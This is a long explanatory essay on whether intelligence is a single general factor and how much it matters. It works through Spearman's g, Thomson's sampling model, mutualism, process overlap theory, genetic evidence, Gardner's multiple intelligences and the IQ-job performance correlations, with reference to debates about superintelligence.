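# Is intelligence one thing, and does it matter much? The arguments against, and why able people accept them

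## What is being denied when people deny that intelligence matters

Intelligence, in ordinary speech and in most of psychology, is the ability to understand, learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tested people for differences in it for more than a century. For about as long, critics have disputed what the tests measure, whether the scores reflect one ability or many, and how much the scores are related to the course of people's lives. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasts of superintelligence, meaning an AI system or group of systems far better than humans at nearly all mental work, usually assume that a machine can be much more intelligent than a person and that this would have large effects. Anyone who thinks intelligence is unreal or unimportant has a quick reason to dismiss such forecasts.

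The modern argument goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, usually written *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the single statistical dimension that best summarises these correlations. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that *g* is not real, and in *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed several separate intelligences. After Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve* (1994) set off a public quarrel, the American Psychological Association appointed eleven psychologists, some of them critics of the testing tradition, to state what the field knew. They agreed unanimously on a report, *Intelligence* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996).

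In 2019 the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb published *IQ is largely a pseudoscientific swindle*. AI researchers had a related dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). LeCun and three co-authors have since argued LeCun's position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026).

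### Three things the word can mean

Neisser and colleagues report that researchers in the 1980s asked two dozen prominent theorists to define intelligence and got two dozen somewhat different definitions. Most of the confusion in this dispute comes from three definitions.

In the psychology of testing, intelligence means whatever makes some people do better than others on mental tests. Common tests ask people to explain words, complete a series of pictures or find the odd word out, and the testers combine the results into an overall score. Intelligence in this sense is a comparison between people, and it covers only the abilities that the tests sample. Neisser and colleagues cite Brazilian street children who had failed mathematics at school but did all the arithmetic their trade required.

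Many people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" to mean something that hardly differs from one person to the next. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence as what separates humans from mice, rather than what separates nerds from jocks. This definition covers the engineering behind a Moon landing, but also an orator's ability to persuade a crowd and a soldier's ability to aim.

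AI theorists often prefer a definition that mentions neither tests nor humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions before writing their own, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they identified three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarized these as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

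In everyday speech, people switch among all of these. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry argues in *Street Smarts* (2021) that to call someone intelligent is to call them comparatively good at intellectual problems that the speaker thinks are worth solving. If he is right, two people can agree about what everyone can do and still disagree about who is intelligent.

### The physicist and the politician

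Suppose a physicist has superb test scores and no following, while a politician with ordinary scores can hold any crowd and wins office after office. If intelligence means what testing psychologists mean by it, the physicist has more intelligence, the politician has more power, and the pair is a small piece of evidence that intelligence matters less than clever people suppose. "The physicists are not running the world", as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) puts it in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

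Intelligence can also mean what humans have and mice lack. In this sense, the physicist and the politician are nearly equal, both far ahead of the mouse, and the politician's career is an example of what intelligence can do. *Isn't intelligence overrated?* uses this broad sense when it argues that charisma comes from processes in the brain, many of them unconscious, as much as book learning does. That answer is correct as far as it goes, but so broad a definition provides no scale for measuring intelligence and no way to tell which of the abilities it includes produce the results.

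If intelligence means the ability to reach goals in many settings, the politician may well be more intelligent than the physicist, whose inability to win elections counts as a lack of intelligence. The comparison then cannot show that intelligence is unimportant, because the definition already includes success at reaching goals. Patel thinks this makes the definition useless, because it equates intelligence with power and so makes Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

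That objection seems too quick. Legg and Hutter's other paper of the same year, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), stresses situations that the agent could not wholly anticipate, and one career in one country is a small sample of those. Patel himself traces Donald Trump's power to a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and that legitimacy is part of the setting. Applying the definition would mean asking how Trump would do in many other settings, most of which have no office to hold. The definition therefore survives the objection about Stalin, but nobody can run that test on a person, so it can't be used to rank actual politicians.

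High test scores might also not lead to high office even if ability were very useful to a ruler. *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that voters often do not want a schemer in charge, because they can more easily check that a leader with steady principles will serve their interests. If so, the shortage of physicists in high office partly reflects what voters will accept and is a poor guide to what a very able mind could do by other means. One reply to Patel's essay adds that few people have both a physicist's grasp of nature and a politician's feel for people, whereas a single AI system could in principle learn both.

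### Reading the numbers

Much of the evidence comes as correlations between test scores and something else. A reader needs three pieces of statistics to judge it.

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average of the squared distances between each score and the average score. For example, four people who score 79, 97, 103 and 121 average 100. Their distances from that average are 21, 3, 3 and 21, and the squares of those distances average 225, so the standard deviation is 15.

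Test makers convert raw results to the IQ scale so that the whole population has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 95% of people fall between 70 and 130, roughly one in six exceeds 115, and one in 44 exceeds 130. An IQ is therefore a position among people of the same age. A score of 130 does not mean 30% more intelligence than a score of 100, and a six-year-old and an eighteen-year-old who both score 100 can do very different things. The scale was not designed to measure animals or machines.

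A correlation, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation in a given group. It is calculated by expressing each person's two results as distances from the average in standard deviations, multiplying the two distances, and averaging the products. People who score high on both measures or low on both raise this average, and people who score high on one and low on the other lower it. Neisser and colleagues give a correlation of about .50 between IQ and school grades. With that correlation, the best straight-line prediction for a pupil with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average, is grades one standard deviation above average.

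The square of *r* has a meaning of its own. Each guess about grades is *r* times the pupil's distance from the average in IQ, so the guesses spread out *r* times as widely as the grades themselves. Variance is a squared quantity, and the variance of the guesses is therefore *r*² times the variance of the grades:

variance of grades = *r*² (the share that IQ predicts) + (1 − *r*²) (the share left over)

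When IQ and grades correlate at *r* = .50, 25% of the variance in grades is shared with IQ and 75% is not. Statisticians call the 25% "variance explained", which is misleading because it means only that one measure predicts the other. The figure would be the same whether ability raised grades, good schooling raised IQ, or a comfortable home raised both.

The same data can also make the link between IQ and grades look weak or strong, depending on whether a writer uses *r* or its square. With a correlation of 0.5, a writer who wants to play down the link can point out that 75% of the variance in grades remains unexplained, while one who wants to emphasise it can say that people with an IQ of 130 get grades a full standard deviation above the mean, on average.

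Variance explained also reflects only factors that differ among the people studied. Nearly every marathon runner has two lungs, so the number of lungs explains almost none of the variance in finishing times, even though lungs are essential to running. Similarly, a low correlation between IQ and income would be informative about differences among people, but it would not show how much the abilities nearly everyone shares contribute to anyone's having an income at all.

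### Four different denials

"Intelligence doesn't matter" can stand for any of these claims:

- Intelligence is not real.
- Intelligence is real, but it is not one thing.
- Intelligence is one thing, but it explains little of who succeeds.
- Intelligence matters among humans, but more of it than humans have would add little.

Each can be true while the other three are false, and evidence for one is often no evidence at all for its neighbour.

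In *The Myth of Intelligence*, published in the magazine of the radical group Science for the People, Orbach, Schwartz and colleagues (1978) declare that "intelligence as a biological entity does not exist; it is purely a social construct". They do not deny that some students understand the teacher sooner than others. They object that an observer sees only quick learning and infers an inner capacity to explain it, and that this supposed explanation hides the social process that made the student quick. They would drop the word "intelligence" altogether, as feminists of the time wanted people to stop calling women beautiful.

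People do infer intelligence from behaviour, but that does not show that it is a fiction, since they infer a good memory the same way. A better test is whether people who are quick at one kind of problem tend to be quick at others, which is a question about data. The claim that intelligence is a fiction also confuses two ways of being unreal. Curry (2025), in *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds*, holds that IQ is a real pattern among people, which exists however anyone describes them, but that no working part of the mind corresponds to it. He grants that the second claim is controversial, since some researchers still hope to find such a part. If Curry is right, Orbach and her co-authors could be correct that no biological entity corresponds to the word "intelligence" and still be wrong that the word describes nothing.

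Gardner is the best-known proponent of the view that intelligence is real but not one thing. He adds musical, bodily and personal intelligences to the ones that tests sample. This view does not imply that the separate abilities are any less powerful. Even if skill at mathematics, persuasion and planning were unrelated, each might still decide who wins a war or founds a company, and a machine could still surpass people at all of them. LeCun's denial instead concerns how wide a range of tasks the human mind can learn.

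Something can be a single quantity and still explain little of who succeeds. Height is real and one number describes it, but it barely predicts how well an accountant will do the job. Taleb makes this kind of claim about IQ, writing in a 2025 note that it "explains almost nothing" in education, occupation and income. His view fits only partly, because he does not accept that the tests capture intelligence. He calls what they measure an inferior form of it, so he is criticizing the score and not ability in some larger sense. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as "little". Neisser and colleagues estimate that IQ accounts for about one-sixth of the variance in income, which corresponds to a correlation of about .4. They write that whether this makes intelligence a major cause of income depends on what one means by "major", which is a separate question from whether it is a cause.

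The remaining denial is that more intelligence than humans have would add little. On this view, intelligence is rather like a driver's eyesight, where poor sight is a serious handicap but sight much sharper than normal hardly helps. Patel comes nearest to holding this view, though only for single minds. He accepts the economist Garett Jones's view that IQ correlates modestly with income among individuals but strongly with national outcomes when averaged by country, because people in smarter societies cooperate and save more. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper in a country that grew rich and powerful through the work of many such men. Patel therefore still forecasts very large effects from machine intelligence, but he expects them to come from automated firms outcompeting everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, not from one AI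 outthinking the world. Correlations among people cannot settle what a single mind far beyond the human range could do, because no sample of people has ever included one.

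## What a general factor shows, and what it does not

Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively with one another, so people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, although they reject the usual explanation of it. Among the 29 tests of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, the correlations range from .046, between a memory test and a visual one, to .728, between two tests of mathematics. These figures come from *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a defence of the general factor by a blogger who writes as Dalliard. He also describes a Minnesota study in which twins who had grown up apart, and many of their relatives, took 42 tests from three batteries. All 861 correlations were positive.

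The data refute the claim that "intelligence is not real" if it means that no such pattern exists. We don't yet know what produces the pattern, including whether it has a single cause.

### How Spearman got a factor out of test scores

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, proposed that one general factor lies behind all the correlations. On his theory a test score has two parts. One reflects the general factor *g*, and the other is specific to the test and includes luck on the day. With everything in standard deviations from the average, the score on test 1 is

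score₁ = L₁ × *g* + specific part₁

L₁ is the factor loading of test 1, which in a model with one factor is the correlation between the test and *g*. Spearman assumed that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through *g*. A correlation is the average product of two scores. If we multiply out the scores on tests 1 and 2, every term averages to zero except L₁ × L₂, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

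Suppose three tests correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Block patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | .56 | .48 |
| Number series | .56 | 1 | .42 |
| Block patterns | .48 | .42 | 1 |

Then L₁L₂ = .56, L₁L₃ = .48 and L₂L₃ = .42. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels everything but L₁², which is .56 × .48 / .42 = .64, so the vocabulary test's loading, L₁, is .8. Dividing .56 and .48 by .8 gives loadings of .7 for number series and .6 for block patterns. Squaring each loading gives the share of that test's variance that *g* accounts for, which is 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average.

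Nobody observed *g* in this calculation. The three loadings came from three correlations, and almost any three positive correlations would have given an answer (though some sets give a loading above 1, which is impossible). Three tests therefore cannot confirm the theory, but four can at least show that it is wrong, because they have six correlations and only four loadings. If a fourth test has a loading of .5, it must correlate at .40, .35 and .30 with the other three. Spearman checked this with tetrads, his name for differences between products of correlations that must be zero if one factor is enough. Here one tetrad is (.48 × .35) − (.40 × .42) = .168 − .168 = 0.

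Spearman's own data fit his theory. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a fierce critic of *g*, grants in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that the original theory was scientific, because it made predictions that could fail. Those predictions did fail when researchers used larger and more varied collections of tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than a shared general factor can account for. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several unrelated primary abilities instead, but these turned out to correlate too. Most researchers now use a hierarchy, with the tests at the bottom, group abilities such as verbal and spatial ability in the middle, and *g* at the top.

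In that hierarchy, *g* explains much of the difference in people's test scores, but far from all of it. Kovacs and Conway put its usual share at 40% or 50% of the total variance in a varied set of tests. When the psychologist John Carroll analysed the Woodcock-Johnson data, *g* accounted for 59% of the variance that the tests had in common, and nine narrower factors accounted for the rest. So even on the figures that defenders of *g* cite, about half of the differences among people on mental tests have some other source.

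### The same table without a general cause

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist and long-standing opponent of Spearman, published another way that such correlations could arise. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small abilities, equally important and uncorrelated with one another. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of those abilities. Say the vocabulary test draws on 64% of the abilities, number series on 49% and block patterns on 36%.

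Vocabulary then uses 6,400 abilities and number series uses 4,900. Since the draws are random, 64% of the 4,900 should also be among the 6,400, so the two tests should share 3,136. The correlation between two such sums is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. The square root of 6,400 × 4,900 is 5,600, and 3,136 / 5,600 is .56. The same calculation gives .48 for vocabulary and block patterns and .42 for number series and block patterns. These are the same correlations from which Spearman's method extracted a general factor, but here they were produced without a general cause.

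In the general formula, which Tredoux (2025) gives in a commentary on the dispute, two tests that draw on proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the pool have an expected correlation of √*p*₁ × √*p*₂. The square root of each proportion serves as the test's factor loading, so a fourth test would also pass the tetrad check. Shalizi notes in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a notebook updated in July 2025, that in a large pool it makes no difference whether each test draws a fixed number of abilities or a coin toss decides whether each ability is included.

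Tredoux objects that Thomson's model is only Spearman's, built from the bottom up. Thomson has to assume a pool of abilities that help with any problem, and Tredoux regards that pool as general intelligence divided into parts. The arithmetic supports him to a point. If we add up all 10,000 abilities for each person, the total correlates with the vocabulary test at 6,400 / √(6,400 × 10,000), or .8, and with the other two tests at .7 and .6. The total therefore behaves exactly as *g* does. Spearman seems to have seen this, since an appendix to *The Abilities of Man* (1927) has a section on the compatibility of "chance" with his theory.

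The two models do differ about causes. If *g* were a single thing, such as the speed at which nerves conduct signals, one change to it would improve performance on every test. If it were instead the total of 10,000 unrelated abilities, someone would have to improve them one by one.

Shalizi took Thomson's argument further by simulation. He assumed no abilities at all and generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance. Any table of positive correlations must mathematically yield a factor on which every test has a positive loading, and the simulation showed that this factor will often account for a large share of the variance too. The average fell to 43% with six tests, so these figures are only loosely comparable with those from real batteries of a dozen or more tests.

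He then built a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests, the number in a widely used Wechsler intelligence scale. The tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities, of which 500 could be shared between tests and the rest were each specific to one test. Only three abilities entered into all 11 tests. Shalizi generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people and ran a standard factor analysis. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, with loadings from .42 to .96, and the scores passed the usual statistical check for whether a single factor is enough. Over a thousand repetitions, the factor's average share of the variance was lower, at 29%, which is close to the third or so that Shalizi considers typical of real tests.

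Shalizi's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the title of his essay. A strong general factor is not evidence for a single cause, because thousands of independent causes would produce one too. Shalizi says that a single cause may still exist. He also does not offer Thomson's model as a description of the mind, and he says its main defect is that its general factor is too clean. Real test scores fail the check that his simulated scores passed.

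### What Dalliard's reply refutes

Shalizi also claims that tests correlate because psychologists design them to, and that psychologists would reject any proposed intelligence test that didn't correlate with the existing ones. Dalliard replies with examples of tests that were not designed to measure *g* but produced a general factor anyway. The developers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded *g* as a statistical artefact and built their tests to measure nine broad abilities. Carroll found that most of the tests loaded more heavily on *g* than on the ability they were supposed to measure. The designers of another battery, the CAS, started from a theory of four mental processes that has no place for *g*, but other researchers found that its general factor was statistically indistinguishable from that of a later Woodcock-Johnson edition. Jean Piaget designed his tasks to study how children's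 thinking develops, not to rank children. When researchers gave 27 of these tasks to 150 children, they found a strong general factor, although the sample included an unusually large number of children with mild intellectual disability, which inflates correlations.

For a time, the best counterexample came from J. P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 separate abilities. He reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations among his tests did not differ from zero. But his subjects were mostly university students, and a group that varies less than the whole population shows smaller correlations, which statisticians call range restriction. In Shalizi's own random data, two imaginary tests correlated at .241 among everyone, but at only .017 among those who scored above 120 on one of them. A later reanalysis that corrected Guilford's data for such effects found positive correlations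 throughout.

I think this settles the point about design, though not quite as Dalliard puts it. Psychologists who wanted uncorrelated abilities had every reason to keep tests that did not correlate, and they found almost none.

The reply does not settle the argument about causes, since Dalliard accepts that Thomson's model and a single-cause model fit the correlations equally well. He argues that the difference matters less than Shalizi thinks, because a person's height is also just a sum of the lengths of many bones, and people still differ in height along one dimension.

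In *g a statistical myth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter complained that Dalliard attacks Thomson's model as though Shalizi believed in it. The commenter also wanted Shalizi to offer a believable model of how thought works that contains nothing like *g* and still fits the data. Two groups of psychologists have tried to supply such a model.

### Abilities that help one another grow

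*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) uses mathematics from ecology. In a healthy lake, the water, plants and fish may all be in good condition because each supports the others, so a biologist would not look for a single "lake factor". Mutualism is the idea that mental processes also support each other while a child develops. For instance, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory.

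The growth equation for process *i* is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of the process, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on such things as the size of the brain systems it uses. *M*ᵢⱼ is how much process *j* helps process *i*, and the sum runs over all the other processes. The first half of the equation describes growth that starts fast and stops at the limit, and the second half adds the help from the other processes.

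A process stops growing when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, which is its own limit plus the help it receives from the other processes. Van der Maas and his co-authors simulated 16 processes with an average limit of 3 and set every *M* to .05. A typical process then stops growing when *x* = 3 + (15 × .05 × *x*), which gives *x* = 12, four times what it would reach alone.

They drew the 16 limits independently, so a simulated person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. The finished abilities still correlated. Solving the equation for all 16 processes at once gives each a final level proportional to its own limit plus one-fifth of the sum of all the limits. Because every ability includes that sum, any two should correlate at about .51. In the simulated scores of 1,000 people, the correlations were close to .5, and a single factor fitted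 them well. The results looked almost the same when the researchers removed the help and made the limits themselves correlate at .5, as a single biological cause might, but the correlations vanished when they removed the help and kept the limits independent.

The positive manifold still appears if some processes compete instead of helping each other, as when time spent on chess leaves less time for something else. If processes help closely related ones more than distant ones, the scores form a hierarchy like the one in real data. In all these versions, two people can have equal scores for different reasons, one because their limit for memory is exceptionally high and the other because none of their limits is low.

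This shows only that mutualism could produce the correlations. The values of *M* are arbitrary, and the 2006 simulations did not fit the model to actual scores.

### A bottleneck that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway stay closer to Thomson, but they name the abilities that tests share. These are executive processes, which a person uses to keep a goal in mind, hold attention on a task and shut out distractions. Part of their evidence comes from comparing memory tests. In a word-span test, people hear words and repeat them. In a reading-span test, they read sentences and then recall the last word of each, so they have to remember words while they read. Reading span predicts reasoning scores better than word span does. Repeating digits backwards also correlates more strongly with *g* than repeating them in order.

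In Thomson's theory, small abilities add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. But in process overlap theory, an executive process acts as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of the task on four problems out of ten can solve at most six, whether the problems are verbal or spatial, and a large vocabulary does not help with the other four. People who seldom lose track differ mainly in their specific skills. The theory thus explains why a person's worst performances predict *g* better than their best ones do. Several executive processes can overlap across tests without any one being used in every test, so the theory does not require a single master process.

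Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that *g* is an index, like socioeconomic status. Socioeconomic status summarizes income, education and similar measures, so it doesn't explain why someone has a high income or a college degree. They argue that high *g* doesn't explain good test results either.

The theory's weak point is its executive processes, which Kovacs and Conway admit they can so far define only broadly. If the only evidence for these processes is that many different tests correlate, it is hard to see how they improve on *g*. But the theory does make its own predictions. Correlations between tests should be weaker among abler people, and this effect should be larger for working memory tests than for simple memory tests. Kovacs and Conway report data that support this. A published reply, *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, raises the possibility of a compromise in which *g* is only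 a sum of many things in the brain but is still a real common trait in the mind.

### What could tell these explanations apart

Choosing between a general factor, Thomson's model and mutualism requires evidence other than correlations among adults' test scores. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that no statistical method can distinguish Thomson's model from a general factor using such data, and van der Maas and colleagues note that some versions of mutualism are also equivalent to factor models.

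Some of the evidence comes from brain damage. An injury can ruin someone's spatial ability and leave their verbal ability intact, and an injury elsewhere can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this rules out one general ability that people use for both, because an injury could not then destroy one and spare the other. Arthur Jensen, the leading modern defender of *g*, used the same cases against Thomson's theory that tests correlate because they share many small abilities. He argued that if Thomson were right, an injury that destroys one skill should also damage the other.

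Both arguments count against the views they target, but neither applies to Jensen's. He denied that *g* is a mental process and thought it might be a quality of the whole brain, such as speed. Dalliard quotes him comparing this to two electric motors that run off one battery. As the battery runs down, both motors slow, though they share no parts, and one can break while the other keeps turning. The difficulty for Jensen is identifying what this shared quality is. Kovacs and Conway mention the condition of the white matter, the wiring between brain regions, as a promising candidate, but it explains only 10% of the variance in *g*.

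Average intelligence test scores rose through much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but they rose unevenly. Gains on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, were as high as 15 IQ points per generation, while gains on vocabulary and mental arithmetic were only two or three points in half a century. This is evidence against the trend being caused by a rise in a single quantity, but differences between people of the same generation may have different causes.

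One way to test whether abilities are connected is to train one and see whether others improve. Dalliard cites a 2013 review of working-memory training that found short-term gains on the trained abilities and no transfer to others. This result fits all three explanations of the general factor. It is what one would expect if *g* were a fixed property of the brain. The mutualism equation also implies it for brief training, because final levels depend on the processes' limits and the links between them, so a temporary push to one process fades. In Thomson's model, improving a few abilities out of thousands would have effects too small to notice.

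Mutualism fits the evidence on young children better. In a 1949 study that others have often repeated, test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18, while scores from about age 11 predicted it well. In the mutualism equation, starting levels and growth rates affect early scores but not the level a process finally reaches, so early scores should predict little about later ones. A defender of *g* can answer that tests for babies measure something else. A better study would be to follow the same children for years and check whether those ahead in vocabulary gain more in reasoning, and whether those ahead in reasoning gain more in vocabulary.

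### What the genes add

Defenders of *g* also appeal to heredity, so molecular genetics might seem able to decide the matter.

Dalliard cites twin research in which the genetic correlations between different mental abilities were close to 1. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic differences affect two traits, so a value near 1 would mean that the abilities share nearly all their genetic influences.

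Studies that read DNA directly give less evidence of a single factor. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* modelled 12 cognitive measures from UK Biobank, a very large British health study. A single genetic factor fitted poorly, scoring .71 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Three correlated factors scored .96, and the highest genetic correlation between any two of them was .65. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* extracted one genetic factor from 12 tests for its own analysis, but says that the best-fitting model would be a hierarchy with verbal and nonverbal groups.

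This resembles what happened to Spearman's theory, when one factor failed and a hierarchy replaced it. It does not refute a general genetic factor, because researchers can always place one above three positively correlated factors, for the same reason that three tests nearly always yield three loadings. A good fit would not establish a single cause either, because a gene that improves memory will also improve vocabulary if memory helps vocabulary grow. Shalizi adds that any sum of heritable traits is heritable, including the meaningless sum of a person's height and blood fat level.

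The effects of individual genetic variants could be more revealing. If a variant acts only by raising *g*, its effects on the three tests in the worked example must be in the ratio 8 to 7 to 6. If it improves one of Thomson's small abilities, it should affect only the tests that use that ability. In the mutualism simulation, a variant that raises the limit for memory alone would raise memory six times as much as any other process. If variants mostly fit the 8 to 7 to 6 ratio, that would be evidence for a common path from genes to scores, although the path might still have many parts.

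*Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area* found that the genetic overlap between *g* and brain structure differs from one part of the cortex to another. This is not obviously what we would expect if *g* were a quality spread evenly through the brain, such as speed, but the size and thickness of the cortex are poor measures of a quality like that. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* describes the biological mechanisms that mental abilities share as still relatively elusive after more than a century of debate.

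### Gould's charge that *g* turns a summary into a thing

Stephen Jay Gould objected in *The Mismeasure of Man* that psychologists had computed a summary of correlations and then treated it as an object in the head, a mistake philosophers call reification. Gould had good grounds for the charge, since Spearman took *g* to reflect a kind of "mental energy", as Science News' *Essence of g* recounts.

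Gould also pointed out that different sets of factors can describe the same correlations, much as a town can be located by north and east or by distances along two slanting roads. One set has a large general factor. Statisticians can "rotate" it to get another set that fits the data equally well, which may have a verbal and a spatial factor but no general one. Gould reasoned that if there are no mathematical grounds for preferring either description, neither can be taken as what is really there.

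Defenders of *g* reply that the verbal and spatial factors in such a description usually correlate with each other, and that this correlation needs explaining too, which brings the general factor back one level up. They are right about the statistics, but Shalizi shows how little this implies about the mind. Even if verbal, spatial and problem-solving ability sat in separate parts of the brain, shared no genes and could be trained separately, they could still correlate, because poor nutrition, disease and stress in childhood harm all three. The factor at the top would then be a single, real cause, but it would be something like the quality of a child's surroundings rather than a mental ability.

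So Gould was right that a factor is not automatically a thing, but that does not make *g* unreal or useless. The cost of living is also an index calculated from many prices, and a rise in it still affects people with fixed incomes. Unlike an ordinary ability, *g* describes differences among people, or in later applications among AI systems, and would not exist without those differences. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but not *g*.

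### Gardner's separate intelligences

If musical, spatial, linguistic and other intelligences are separate, as Howard Gardner's theory holds, people's scores on them should be largely unrelated. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon examined this in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of eight proposed intelligences. They found a large general factor. The linguistic, mathematical and spatial tests loaded substantially on it, as did the tests of understanding nature and other people. Tests that depended more on the senses, movement or personality had lower loadings, most clearly the tests of bodily skill.

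A supporter of Gardner can object that written tests of any ability tend to require language and logic, which would make the abilities look more alike than they are. That may account for some of the correlation between scores. It would not explain why people who do well in one of language, mathematics and spatial reasoning tend to do well in the other two, and those correlations are among the best documented in psychology.

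The results for bodily skill are more favourable to Gardner. If athletic or musical talent counts as intelligence, intelligence has parts that are only loosely connected. Dalliard dismisses this as playing with words, since such talents have little intellectual content. But the choice of what to call intellectual affects his own side too. The positive manifold is a finding about *mental* tests, and excluding a skill from that group because it does not correlate with the rest makes the finding true by definition. This problem does not arise for language, mathematics and spatial reasoning, which people counted as intellectual long before anyone calculated a correlation. Gardner's theory is therefore wrong about the abilities most people mean by intelligence, and partly right about others they might or might not include.

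Van der Maas and colleagues point out that their mutualism model, which can produce a general factor, instead produces independent intelligences if the links between groups of processes become weak enough. On that account, the number of intelligences depends on how much different skills help one another during development.

### Weaker correlations among abler people

The remaining argument is that ability is less general among very able people, even if it is general for most. Kovacs and Conway, citing a 2017 meta-analysis by Blum and Holling among other work, report that mental tests correlate less strongly among people with high overall ability than among people with low ability, a pattern called ability differentiation. Kovacs and Conway describe ability as more general below the average IQ and quite specific at the top.

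Range restriction alone can weaken the correlations between tests among high scorers, so weak correlations among, say, mathematics students don't establish that abilities are more distinct at higher levels of *g*. A fair comparison needs a high-scoring and a low-scoring group whose scores vary equally. Where the effect is real, it counts against the simplest form of Spearman's theory, in which each test has one loading that applies to everybody. It is less of a problem for *g* in general, because the weaker correlations are still positive and, as Dalliard notes, Spearman himself believed that abilities become more distinct as *g* rises.

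Process overlap theory explains this more naturally, since a bottleneck matters most to the people it holds back. On either account, two people with an IQ of 90 are more likely to have similar strengths than two people with an IQ of 140, and for the second pair a profile of separate abilities is more informative than the total score.

### What survives

The correlations between tests have appeared even in whole batteries that opponents built to avoid them, and they do not depend much on the choice of tests. Researchers compared the general factors from the three batteries in the Minnesota twin study and could not distinguish them statistically. Kovacs and Conway accept this result, and for that reason do not regard IQ as arbitrary. The case for a single cause is weaker. Nobody has identified one, and a general factor can also arise from overlapping abilities, from abilities that strengthen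 one another as they develop, or from a shared bottleneck. Tredoux argued in a 2025 commentary that Thomson's model contains *g* under another name, but the commentary reinterprets the old mathematics and offers no new measurement that would separate the explanations.

In 1950 Thomson suggested that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index, but conceded that *g* could still have "a very real existence in the sense of being both useful and influential". According to Tredoux, he removed this concession from the next edition of his book.

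## How much intelligence explains of success among people

What produces *g* is a separate question from how much it affects people's lives. Those who think it has hardly any effect usually argue that test scores predict success only weakly and that the most successful people are seldom the cleverest. In Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), the research scientist Jay Zagorsky said that professors tend to be very smart but university car parks don't hold many Rolls-Royces, and that "those with high intelligence should not believe they have an advantage".

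Both reasons are roughly accurate as descriptions, but it is much harder to conclude from them that intelligence matters little. The size of a correlation depends on who is in the group, and any correlation well below 1 implies that most of the cleverest people will not be among the most successful.

### Job performance

For years the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was .51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The estimate came from studies by the United States Employment Service, which gave an aptitude test mostly to people already in a job and compared their scores with supervisors' ratings. The raw correlation was .28, and two corrections raised it to .51.

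The first correction is for random error in the ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and such error weakens any correlation with the ratings. To correct for this, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. With a reliability of .60, a correlation of .28 becomes .28 / √.60, or .36.

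The second correction is for range restriction, which also weakened the correlations among Guilford's students. A firm that hires only high scorers ends up with employees who differ less in ability than the applicants did. Let *r* be the correlation among all applicants and *u* the spread of ability among employees as a fraction of the spread among applicants. The correlation among employees is

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

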